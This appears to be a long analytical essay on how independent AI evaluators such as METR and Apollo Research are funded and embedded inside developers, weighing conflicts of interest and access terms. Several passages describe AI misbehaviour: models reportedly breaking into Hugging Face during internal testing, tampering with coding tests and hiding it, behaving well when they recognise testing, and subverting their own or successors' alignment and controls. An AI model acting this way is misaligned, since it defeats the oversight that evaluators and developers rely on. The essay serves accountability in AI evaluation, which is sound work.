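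None of these safeguards will work if the evaluator accepts whatever the developer offers. An evaluator can decline a project, or do the tests and decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. Refusing is easier if the evaluator has other work, such as studying open models, and enough money to pay its staff in the meantime. Any NDA it signs during the negotiations should also let it say that it refused and why. Otherwise the developer can quietly invite a less demanding evaluator, and the public will hear only from the one that accepted.

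## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

METR and Apollo Research fund their growth differently. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Apollo charges for evaluations, has raised money from investors and sells a monitoring product. The source of the money matters because a developer that pays an evaluator can stop paying. Donations solve only part of the problem, because a developer still decides whether a donor-funded evaluator sees its unreleased models, and some donors have themselves invested in AI companies.

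### METR's donations and free tokens

METR's first large sum came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous abilities. METR's share was about $17 million. The Audacious Project's funders include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who give mostly to causes other than AI.

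In November 2025 METR was seeking more funding. It thought each of its three main programmes, on models' abilities, risk assessment and monitoring, could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. In August 2026 it announced roughly $71 million in commitments, nearly five times that total, though donors may pay the money over several years. METR plans to spend some of it on investigating incidents and on tracking how far AI speeds up its own development.

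METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. The UK's AISI has given it money too, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, a public body.

The only support METR accepts from developers is free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and its own engineering. The Hugging Face investigation alone used roughly $400,000 in credits. If a developer withdrew its credits, METR could still pay salaries but might have to stop some of its work.

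Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this awkward by setting the standard that an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR could now afford to buy more of its tokens. If it used $5 million worth a year, they would cost as much as ten researchers on $500,000 each. METR would still need developers' goodwill to test unreleased models, because those are not for sale.

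### Apollo's contracts, investors and product

Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluation should become a functioning industry like older ones, and that evaluators deserve proper pay. But it describes charging clients as the right arrangement only until the field is developed enough for other mechanisms to become promising.

Apollo Research had planned from the start to stop being a nonprofit. In 2023 it told donors on Manifund that it expected to become a public benefit corporation within a year, partly to grow faster and partly to diversify its funding. It said it might take private investment if evaluations looked profitable and donations fell short. Marcus Abramovitch, one of its supporters on Manifund, preferred a nonprofit to a company selling audits, and thought funding in the first few years would determine which Apollo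 became.

The change took about two and a half years and ended in January 2026. Apollo Research said it made the change because demand for its work was rising and it believed AI safety would become a large market. The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round, and investors offered more money than Apollo accepted.

Donors had paid for much of the research the new company wanted to use, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend what remains on its original mission. This prevents investors from taking over donor-funded research without paying for it, but whether the price was fair depends on the valuation, and early AI safety research is hard to value.

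Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", a role first held by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its advisers. The role gives someone inside the company a duty to object, but the other two directors can outvote the mission director. If the board grows to six, Apollo will add a second mission seat, which keeps the share at one third.

Apollo Research says one part of its product, Watcher, monitors coding agents as they work and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. The other part lets a company study past runs to find out what went wrong. Apollo's research and product teams work together, and it intends to publish its findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitoring.

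Selling Watcher, its tool for monitoring agents, could bias Apollo towards either lenient or harsh findings. Apollo gives priority to customers at the forefront of building or using agents, so a developer whose models it tests might also buy Watcher, and Apollo would then have more to lose from a harsh report. But evidence that agents deceive people also helps to advertise Watcher. Philanthropy still funds Apollo's policy work and part of its research, which partly protects that work from commercial pressure.

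Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for providing it with other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. A comparable rule would let Apollo sell Watcher to a bank, but not to a developer whose models it evaluates.

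### The two conflict of interest policies

Apollo publishes four rules. It does not take work if payment depends on the outcome. It does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It excludes anyone it considers to have a financial interest in such an organisation from the evaluation. It refuses work that would lead to misrepresenting its research.

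METR's policy covers more kinds of conflict but leaves more to judgement. According to a passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, staff record every potential conflict of the people on a risk assessment and how each person contributed. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would trust the result materially less.

| | METR | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluating a developer | Refuses it | Generally asks for a market price, whatever the result |
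| Other money from that developer | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Gifts from frontier developers' employees | Refuses them | No published rule |
| Free model use | Accepts it | No published rule |
| Staff with conflicts | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Excludes anyone with a financial interest |

Apollo's rule on staff is easier to enforce because it depends on whether someone owns shares. But it would not identify a conflict of interest if an evaluator's closest friend had trained the model. METR's test would, if the staff applying it can judge a colleague's friendship as a stranger would.

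Apollo's ban on payment by results rules out the crudest kind of pressure, in which a developer offers a bonus for a favourable report. A developer can still decline to sign another contract after an unfavourable report, and no Apollo policy can prevent that.

### The Anthropic employees who backed Apollo

Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who together directed $300,000 to Apollo in 2023, both worked at Anthropic at the time. They were regrantors, meaning they chose how to spend money that other people had given to Manifund. Hubinger declared a conflict of interest because he had mentored Apollo's chief executive, but neither listed his job as a conflict.

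METR's current rule bars donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, so it would have excluded the grant even though the money was not the employees' own. Apollo's published rules would still allow the grant, because they cover money from the organisations Apollo evaluates but not from people who work there.

The grant was about an eighth of what Apollo had raised, enough to pay one and a half researchers for a year. Nothing indicates that Anthropic was involved. Hume wrote that Apollo's research areas suited a group outside the big developers because they needed little computing power, and that a London organisation could hire people who would struggle to get an American visa. Hume also noted that earlier work by two of Apollo's founders had contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a method of finding meaningful patterns inside a model.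 A donor may sincerely want good research while working for a company that will benefit from it.

The grant evidently did not stop Apollo from publishing its worrying results on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo had presumably spent the money by then, and a donor has little influence over a recipient when nobody expects another grant.

METR's rule is probably stricter than a single small gift requires, but it means METR never has to guess at a donor's motives or ask critics to trust its guess. The rule would cost a new evaluator more, because many of the people who understand its work and can afford to support it are employees of developers.

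### Which kind of money supports steady growth?

Contracts bring in money as the work increases, so an evaluator can sign one before hiring people to do the work. Contract work also takes less of its leaders' time than appealing to donors, which kept Apollo's leaders from research and management in their first years. Contracts also make the companies that create the risk pay for studying it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and builds tests for models, says in *Funders* that it asks for at least what an industry consultant would charge, so that it does not accidentally subsidise its partners.

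A frontier evaluator is vulnerable because it has very few possible clients. Suppose it has 36 staff who cost $200,000 each, and four developers split the yearly bill of $7.2 million equally. If one leaves, the evaluator loses $1.8 million a year, the cost of nine people. With six months' spending in reserve, it could cover the gap for two years while it looked for another client. With one month's spending, it would have four months. An evaluator that uses up its reserve on hiring is therefore easier to pressure, even if no client intends to do so.

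Donations let an evaluator study things that no client would pay for. METR's *Why donate?* lists a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to commission it. METR argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy, and says independent funding lets it pursue its most promising research.

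However, donors can be slow, and their decisions depend on what they expect other donors to give. Apollo found in 2023 that widespread enthusiasm for its work made fundraising harder, because several funders assumed that someone else had already filled the funding gap or would give more. Abramovitch could not understand why the two largest funders in the field did not pay for everything. His best guess was that they feared creating another company that would speed up AI, or wanted to save their money while others gave.

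A donor-funded evaluator can also have fewer sources of money than one with four clients. Epoch publishes the size of most donations above $70,000. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) gave about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in donations with a stated amount, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. If it stopped funding Epoch, Epoch would have to shrink drastically or sell much more of its work to companies. METR's list of supporters is much longer but includes no amounts, so it doesn't show whether one or two of them provide most of the money.

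Grants usually last longer than the gap between two evaluations, and a foundation seldom ends one because it dislikes a finding about a particular model. An evaluator with $71 million in commitments can lose a developer's cooperation and still pay its staff. That gives it an advantage over an evaluator that would lose access and income at the same time.

Investors are another source of funding, and Apollo has used their money rather than donors' to build its product. Investors accept risks that foundations often avoid, but they normally expect the company to grow and become profitable. This adds to the pressure on Apollo to expand, when its early supporters were already worried about its pace.

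### What donors want

Bak-Coleman argues that putting a charity between an AI company's investors and an evaluator does not make the evaluator independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He compares this to an arrangement of oil companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". To the objection that some of the investors have moved their shares into charitable funds, he answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He suggests that, by METR's own test, a reasonable outsider would trust the result less.

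Some early investors in Anthropic have ties to the funders of METR and Apollo. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both METR and Apollo. Moskovitz is the main source for Coefficient Giving, which made Apollo's largest early grant when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's donors. The donation rule on METR's website covers employees but not investors, so it excludes a small donation from a junior engineer at Anthropic but allows a large grant funded by an early shareholder.

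Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil is weaker on what these donors want. An oil company that funded a study of pollution would hope for a mild result. Tallinn and Moskovitz have spent years paying for warnings about AI, and a donor who believes that AI could destroy humanity may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Both men also have a financial interest in lenient evaluations, and outsiders cannot tell whether that interest outweighs their convictions.

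Donors' views probably affect which subjects evaluators study more than what they find. METR studies loss of control and Apollo studies scheming, the dangers that donors in this field care about most. Both organisations would say that they chose their subjects first and then found people willing to pay. Even so, a foundation mainly concerned with fraud or discrimination would have funded different evaluators, and the public would now know more about those harms. A developer's money would also bias the choice towards whatever the developer needs for its next system card.

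### Undisclosed money: the FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch released in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems specially for it, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that the answers would not appear in any model's training data. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved around 2%.

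Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until about the time of the o3 announcement. Its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI before then. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians did not know this when they contributed. After complaints in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the lack of disclosure had been a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was also preparing a set that OpenAI could not see in full, to check the scores independently.

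Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the version OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December score may have been genuine. But because the arrangement had been secret, people who learned of it had good reason to doubt the score, and Epoch could not immediately settle the question.

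The company's funding would have done less damage if the company had not also been able to read most of the answers and announced its own score, while its contract kept the relationship quiet. An evaluator can avoid this secrecy by insisting on the right to name a funder as soon as it signs the contract, and by telling both contributors and readers. OpenAI's standard terms make that harder because the contract itself may be confidential under them.

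Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and any data-access agreement with industry. It lists OpenAI as its partner in developing FrontierMath and on two further FrontierMath projects in 2026. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, because it reasons that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. By Anthropic's standard, Epoch could not independently evaluate any company whose shares it held. Readers can at least take these disclosures into account, which the FrontierMath mathematicians could not do in 2024.

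### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

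For the other half, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut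 their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much the central pool would have achieved alone. This matters for METR, whose donors have in effect given it the second change without the first. METR does not depend on developers for its salaries, but a developer still chooses whether to invite it. Gyges makes the same objection more bluntly, arguing that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

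A fixed fee from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund could pay evaluators at standard rates. Large developers already have the money, and smaller evaluators would gain a steadier income without having to please any one client. Whoever ran the fund would also need to be independent of the developers, or the fund would have the same conflict of interest.

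Random assignment is harder for AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could take the same kind of sample. A test for scheming needs Apollo or a similar organisation, and only a few organisations can keep an unreleased model secret. A fund could still choose among two or three suitable evaluators, or rotate them among developers every few years.

Repeat checks would work well for some results. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of tasks on the same checkpoint, or reread the runs that the first evaluator had flagged for cheating and see whether it reached the same verdicts. But no instrument measures a model's hidden aims the way a probe measures smoke. Paying evaluators more for accuracy about those aims would in practice reward them for agreeing with whoever checked their work, and both could be wrong.

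Outright falsification is also less likely among AI evaluators than among Gujarat's auditors, because AI evaluators publish under their own names and thousands of people can test a model once it is public. The more plausible danger is that evaluators soften their wording or leave some tests unproposed, and repeating their measurements would not catch either.

In September 2026, Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pool or from government. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

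Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Losing the contract would barely affect Accenture's finances, though its wider business with Anthropic gives it other reasons to stay on good terms. For an evaluator of Apollo's size, a contract worth $2 million a year would pay for ten people.

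## Does placing evaluators inside the developers solve the access problem?

Embedded evaluators can examine how a developer trains and uses its models, which they can't learn by testing a finished model. In autumn 2026 a METR team began working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Embedding gives evaluators better evidence, but so far they have been able to publish only part of it. Each placement also takes a large share of a small organisation's staff.

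### Why a test of the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this arrangement. First, a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could use that time to start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor. Second, many risks depend on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Third, a finished model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well.

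OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so an evaluator who waited for the final checkpoint would have started work after the break-in.

Problems can also arise in training and then become hard to detect. Suppose a model learns to pass coding tasks by tampering with the tests, and the developer starts to penalise this. The model may stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper in ways the developer doesn't notice. The final checkpoint may look equally honest either way. METR faced this question with GPT-5.6 Sol and could not answer it. With the training records, an evaluator could compare checkpoints from before and after the penalty and look for hidden tampering that still earned a reward.

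Apollo Research calls this kind of study a training-run assessment. In a post collected in its *All Science Papers*, it proposes that outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, rewards and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo hopes to do such work itself, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but the argument does not depend on who does the work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes further practical advantages. A developer can show evaluators sensitive systems in its own offices, where physical security is stronger. Evaluators can more easily follow up odd findings. If an incident occurs, they already know the systems and have permission to use them. But evaluators may also come across unrelated trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing, and the work takes up both sides' time.

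Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. AI developers had hosted only a few short placements before September 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though they could not query the model involved. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

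### Apollo's principles

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results.

The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) named four claims that a developer should be able to make. They concern "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them:

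1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The claims depend on one another. A record of internal use that shows no subversion is reassuring only if subversive reasoning would have been visible in it. If training rewarded subversion, a model may pass every test because it recognises that it is being tested.

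Starting from claims keeps a small team's task manageable and makes the developer state exactly what it believes, but it also tends to confine the evaluator to dangers somebody has already thought of. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to investigate more widely and find "unknown unknowns". Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

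EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a six-member METR team company equipment and workspace. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can no longer veto the team's reports, as it could in the spring, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

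METR had much less access for its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published six weeks earlier. It could query the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

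| Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Apollo's four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
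| Goodfire | Models' inner workings, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the evaluators' reports and request delays before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of its terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence for a conclusion but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

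Conversations with employees have stricter rules. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but can also exclude true information that nobody wrote down, which is one of the main things an evaluator gains from talking to staff.

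Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement more fully than the accounts of the other agreements do. Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the raw chain of thought. They can also review some of OpenAI's non-public tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.

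The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a major reason for embedding evaluators is to assess the risks of using models internally before release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a finding about an internal model, although the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

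Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedding exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

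The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The terms also fall short of *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks for the same access that senior employees have for comparable risk assessments, and for candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Even so, OpenAI has agreed to show outsiders training records that they could not previously see, and Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots while criticising their limits.

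### How much is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

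Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement after more than nine of the eleven weeks had passed, so the assessment only partly tests it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR based its main measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

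Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

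METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

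The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure best. AP (2026) reported the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Access to confidential documents also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research by less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This criticism is fair, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. But METR needed only the private report to make it,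 and could have done so without an office at Anthropic.

### What readers could not see

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help its competitors advance faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

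Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help a competitor speed up its own. But the same reason could justify removing almost any good evidence on this question. Anthropic's earlier redactions, in March, covered nothing that much influenced METR's conclusions. METR learned more with deeper access, but its readers had to take more on trust.

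Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and report whether it supported METR's conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organisations and to let them say where they disagree. Readers would not see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of it. This matters because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

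### The staff it takes

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A permanent team of six provides more than eleven times as much work each year. Six people are also about 17% of METR's staff of 35. If METR placed a team of the same size at each of four developers, it would need 24 people:

| Developers with a METR team | People embedded | Share of 35 staff | Share of 25 technical staff, if all are technical |
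|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17% | 24% |
| 2 | 12 | 34% | 48% |
| 3 | 18 | 51% | 72% |
| 4 | 24 | 69% | 96% |

With 24 people embedded, METR would have almost no technical staff left to build tests, study public models or check the embedded teams' work. To keep 29 people working elsewhere in the organisation, as it does now, it would need 53 staff, 18 more than it has. Paying those 18 people $500,000 each would cost $9 million a year. METR could probably afford that, but it already struggles to find suitable recruits.

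Embedding also makes it harder to train recruits. Evaluators who work alone among a developer's engineers need experience, so METR would send its best people first, leaving newcomers with fewer colleagues to teach them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Covering four developers would add at least 16 reports a year, or about one every three weeks, and someone would have to review each one.

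Apollo faces a similar strain. It listed 36 staff earlier in the year, and its pilot at OpenAI will take up to 24 person-months of work. Meanwhile, developers will keep releasing models that Apollo may want to test.

Evaluators could share the work by specialising, as OpenAI's four agreements allow. If four organisations of METR's size each sent six people to a different developer, each would assign 17% of its staff to this work. But they would have to use similar methods to make the developers comparable. If each organisation instead covered one subject at all four developers, comparisons would be easier, but each would need four teams.

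Gyges argues that METR has too few people to check, or even record, what Anthropic's thousands of employees do. That is right if the aim is to supervise the whole company. Six people can still investigate a few important questions thoroughly, but nobody should present their work as general oversight.

### Sympathy with the hosts

Evaluators who work beside the staff they assess, and rely on them for help, may come to share their views. METR is especially exposed to this because some of its staff already had friends at AI companies. Gyges predicts that METR's embedded evaluators will mostly be "hanging out with their friends".

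Sympathy for a developer's staff can influence an evaluator's report without making it dishonest. An evaluator who knows that an overworked team had a good reason to postpone a repair may describe the delay more kindly than an outsider would. The kinder description may even be fairer, but readers can't tell whether it comes from a better understanding of the team or from leniency.

METR's November reports show little leniency. METR criticised Anthropic's wording and thought the company's models had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. But METR had also criticised Anthropic sharply in May, when it was working from outside, and eleven weeks is a short time to become attached to a host company. Leniency is more likely to appear after several years.

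An evaluator could rotate its embedded staff, but it would lose some of the familiarity with the developer's systems that makes embedding useful. It could also ask staff who have never worked at the developer to review each report.

OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods, to protect trade secrets. Cooling-off periods could require yet more staff. If each evaluator spent a year at one developer and then had to wait six months before working at another, each place would need one and a half people on average. Filling 24 places would therefore take 36 people, one more than METR's whole staff, though those waiting could still work on public models.

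### Divided knowledge inside the evaluator

Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical, and METR has similar rules. Embedding evaluators inside developers would restrict sharing much further. If METR had six people at each of four developers, those 24 people would form 276 pairs, of which only 60 would be at the same developer. If developers' secrets had to stay within each team, the other 216 pairs, or 78%, could not freely discuss what they had found.

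Two teams might then see the same dangerous pattern without either knowing that the other had seen it. METR's leaders might also have to defend a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. A leader with access to everything could spot the pattern, but would then know the secrets of four competitors, each of which might object.

The developers could agree in advance on a few reviewers who may see evidence from more than one company, and on a list of what the teams may share. A general description of a problem would often be enough to warn another team without revealing whose model had it. Such an agreement is possible, since METR combined private evidence from four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. However, embedded teams are likely to learn secrets that are harder to describe in general terms.

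### Unequal access

Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but on more restrictive terms than METR's. Some differences make sense, because an evaluator studying biological risks may not need to see how Anthropic's engineers use AI. But a developer that decides how much each evaluator sees could give the most access to the one it expects to be least critical. When two evaluators disagree, readers may not know whether the evaluators saw different evidence or judged the same evidence differently.

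Unequal access can also reinforce itself. The evaluator with the most access learns which questions to ask, attracts better applicants and becomes the obvious choice the next time a developer picks one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

Evaluators also vary in their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, which would probably exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work sounds like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Its research may still be very useful, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders than an assessment written mainly for the public.

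Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. Under a similar agreement, OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If every embedded evaluator published this information, outsiders could compare the developers' openness without learning their secrets.

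However, evaluators should not be judged on access alone. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Redacted evidence from one company's internal systems is especially hard for others to reproduce.

### An invitation the developer can withdraw

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them. Anthropic has committed to ongoing access, but unilaterally.

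Short pilots make the pressure more immediate. Transluce's six-week pilot will end around mid-January, and it hopes to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027 on terms that it and OpenAI have not yet settled. It may therefore be writing its report while it negotiates for better access. Readers could wonder whether it softened its findings even if it did not.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if a developer dislikes a finding. METR already has enough money to survive losing its place at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues want the terms settled in advance and serious concerns passed to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If these measures fail, they want evaluators to go to a government body.

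A contract could also set a minimum term and let the evaluator announce that the developer had ended the placement early, and why. The prospect of embarrassment may be enough to deter developers while they are competing to look responsible. But a developer that expected a seriously damaging report might accept the embarrassment and end the placement anyway, and only a legal right of access would prevent that.

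## Could the law guarantee access, and who would do the work?

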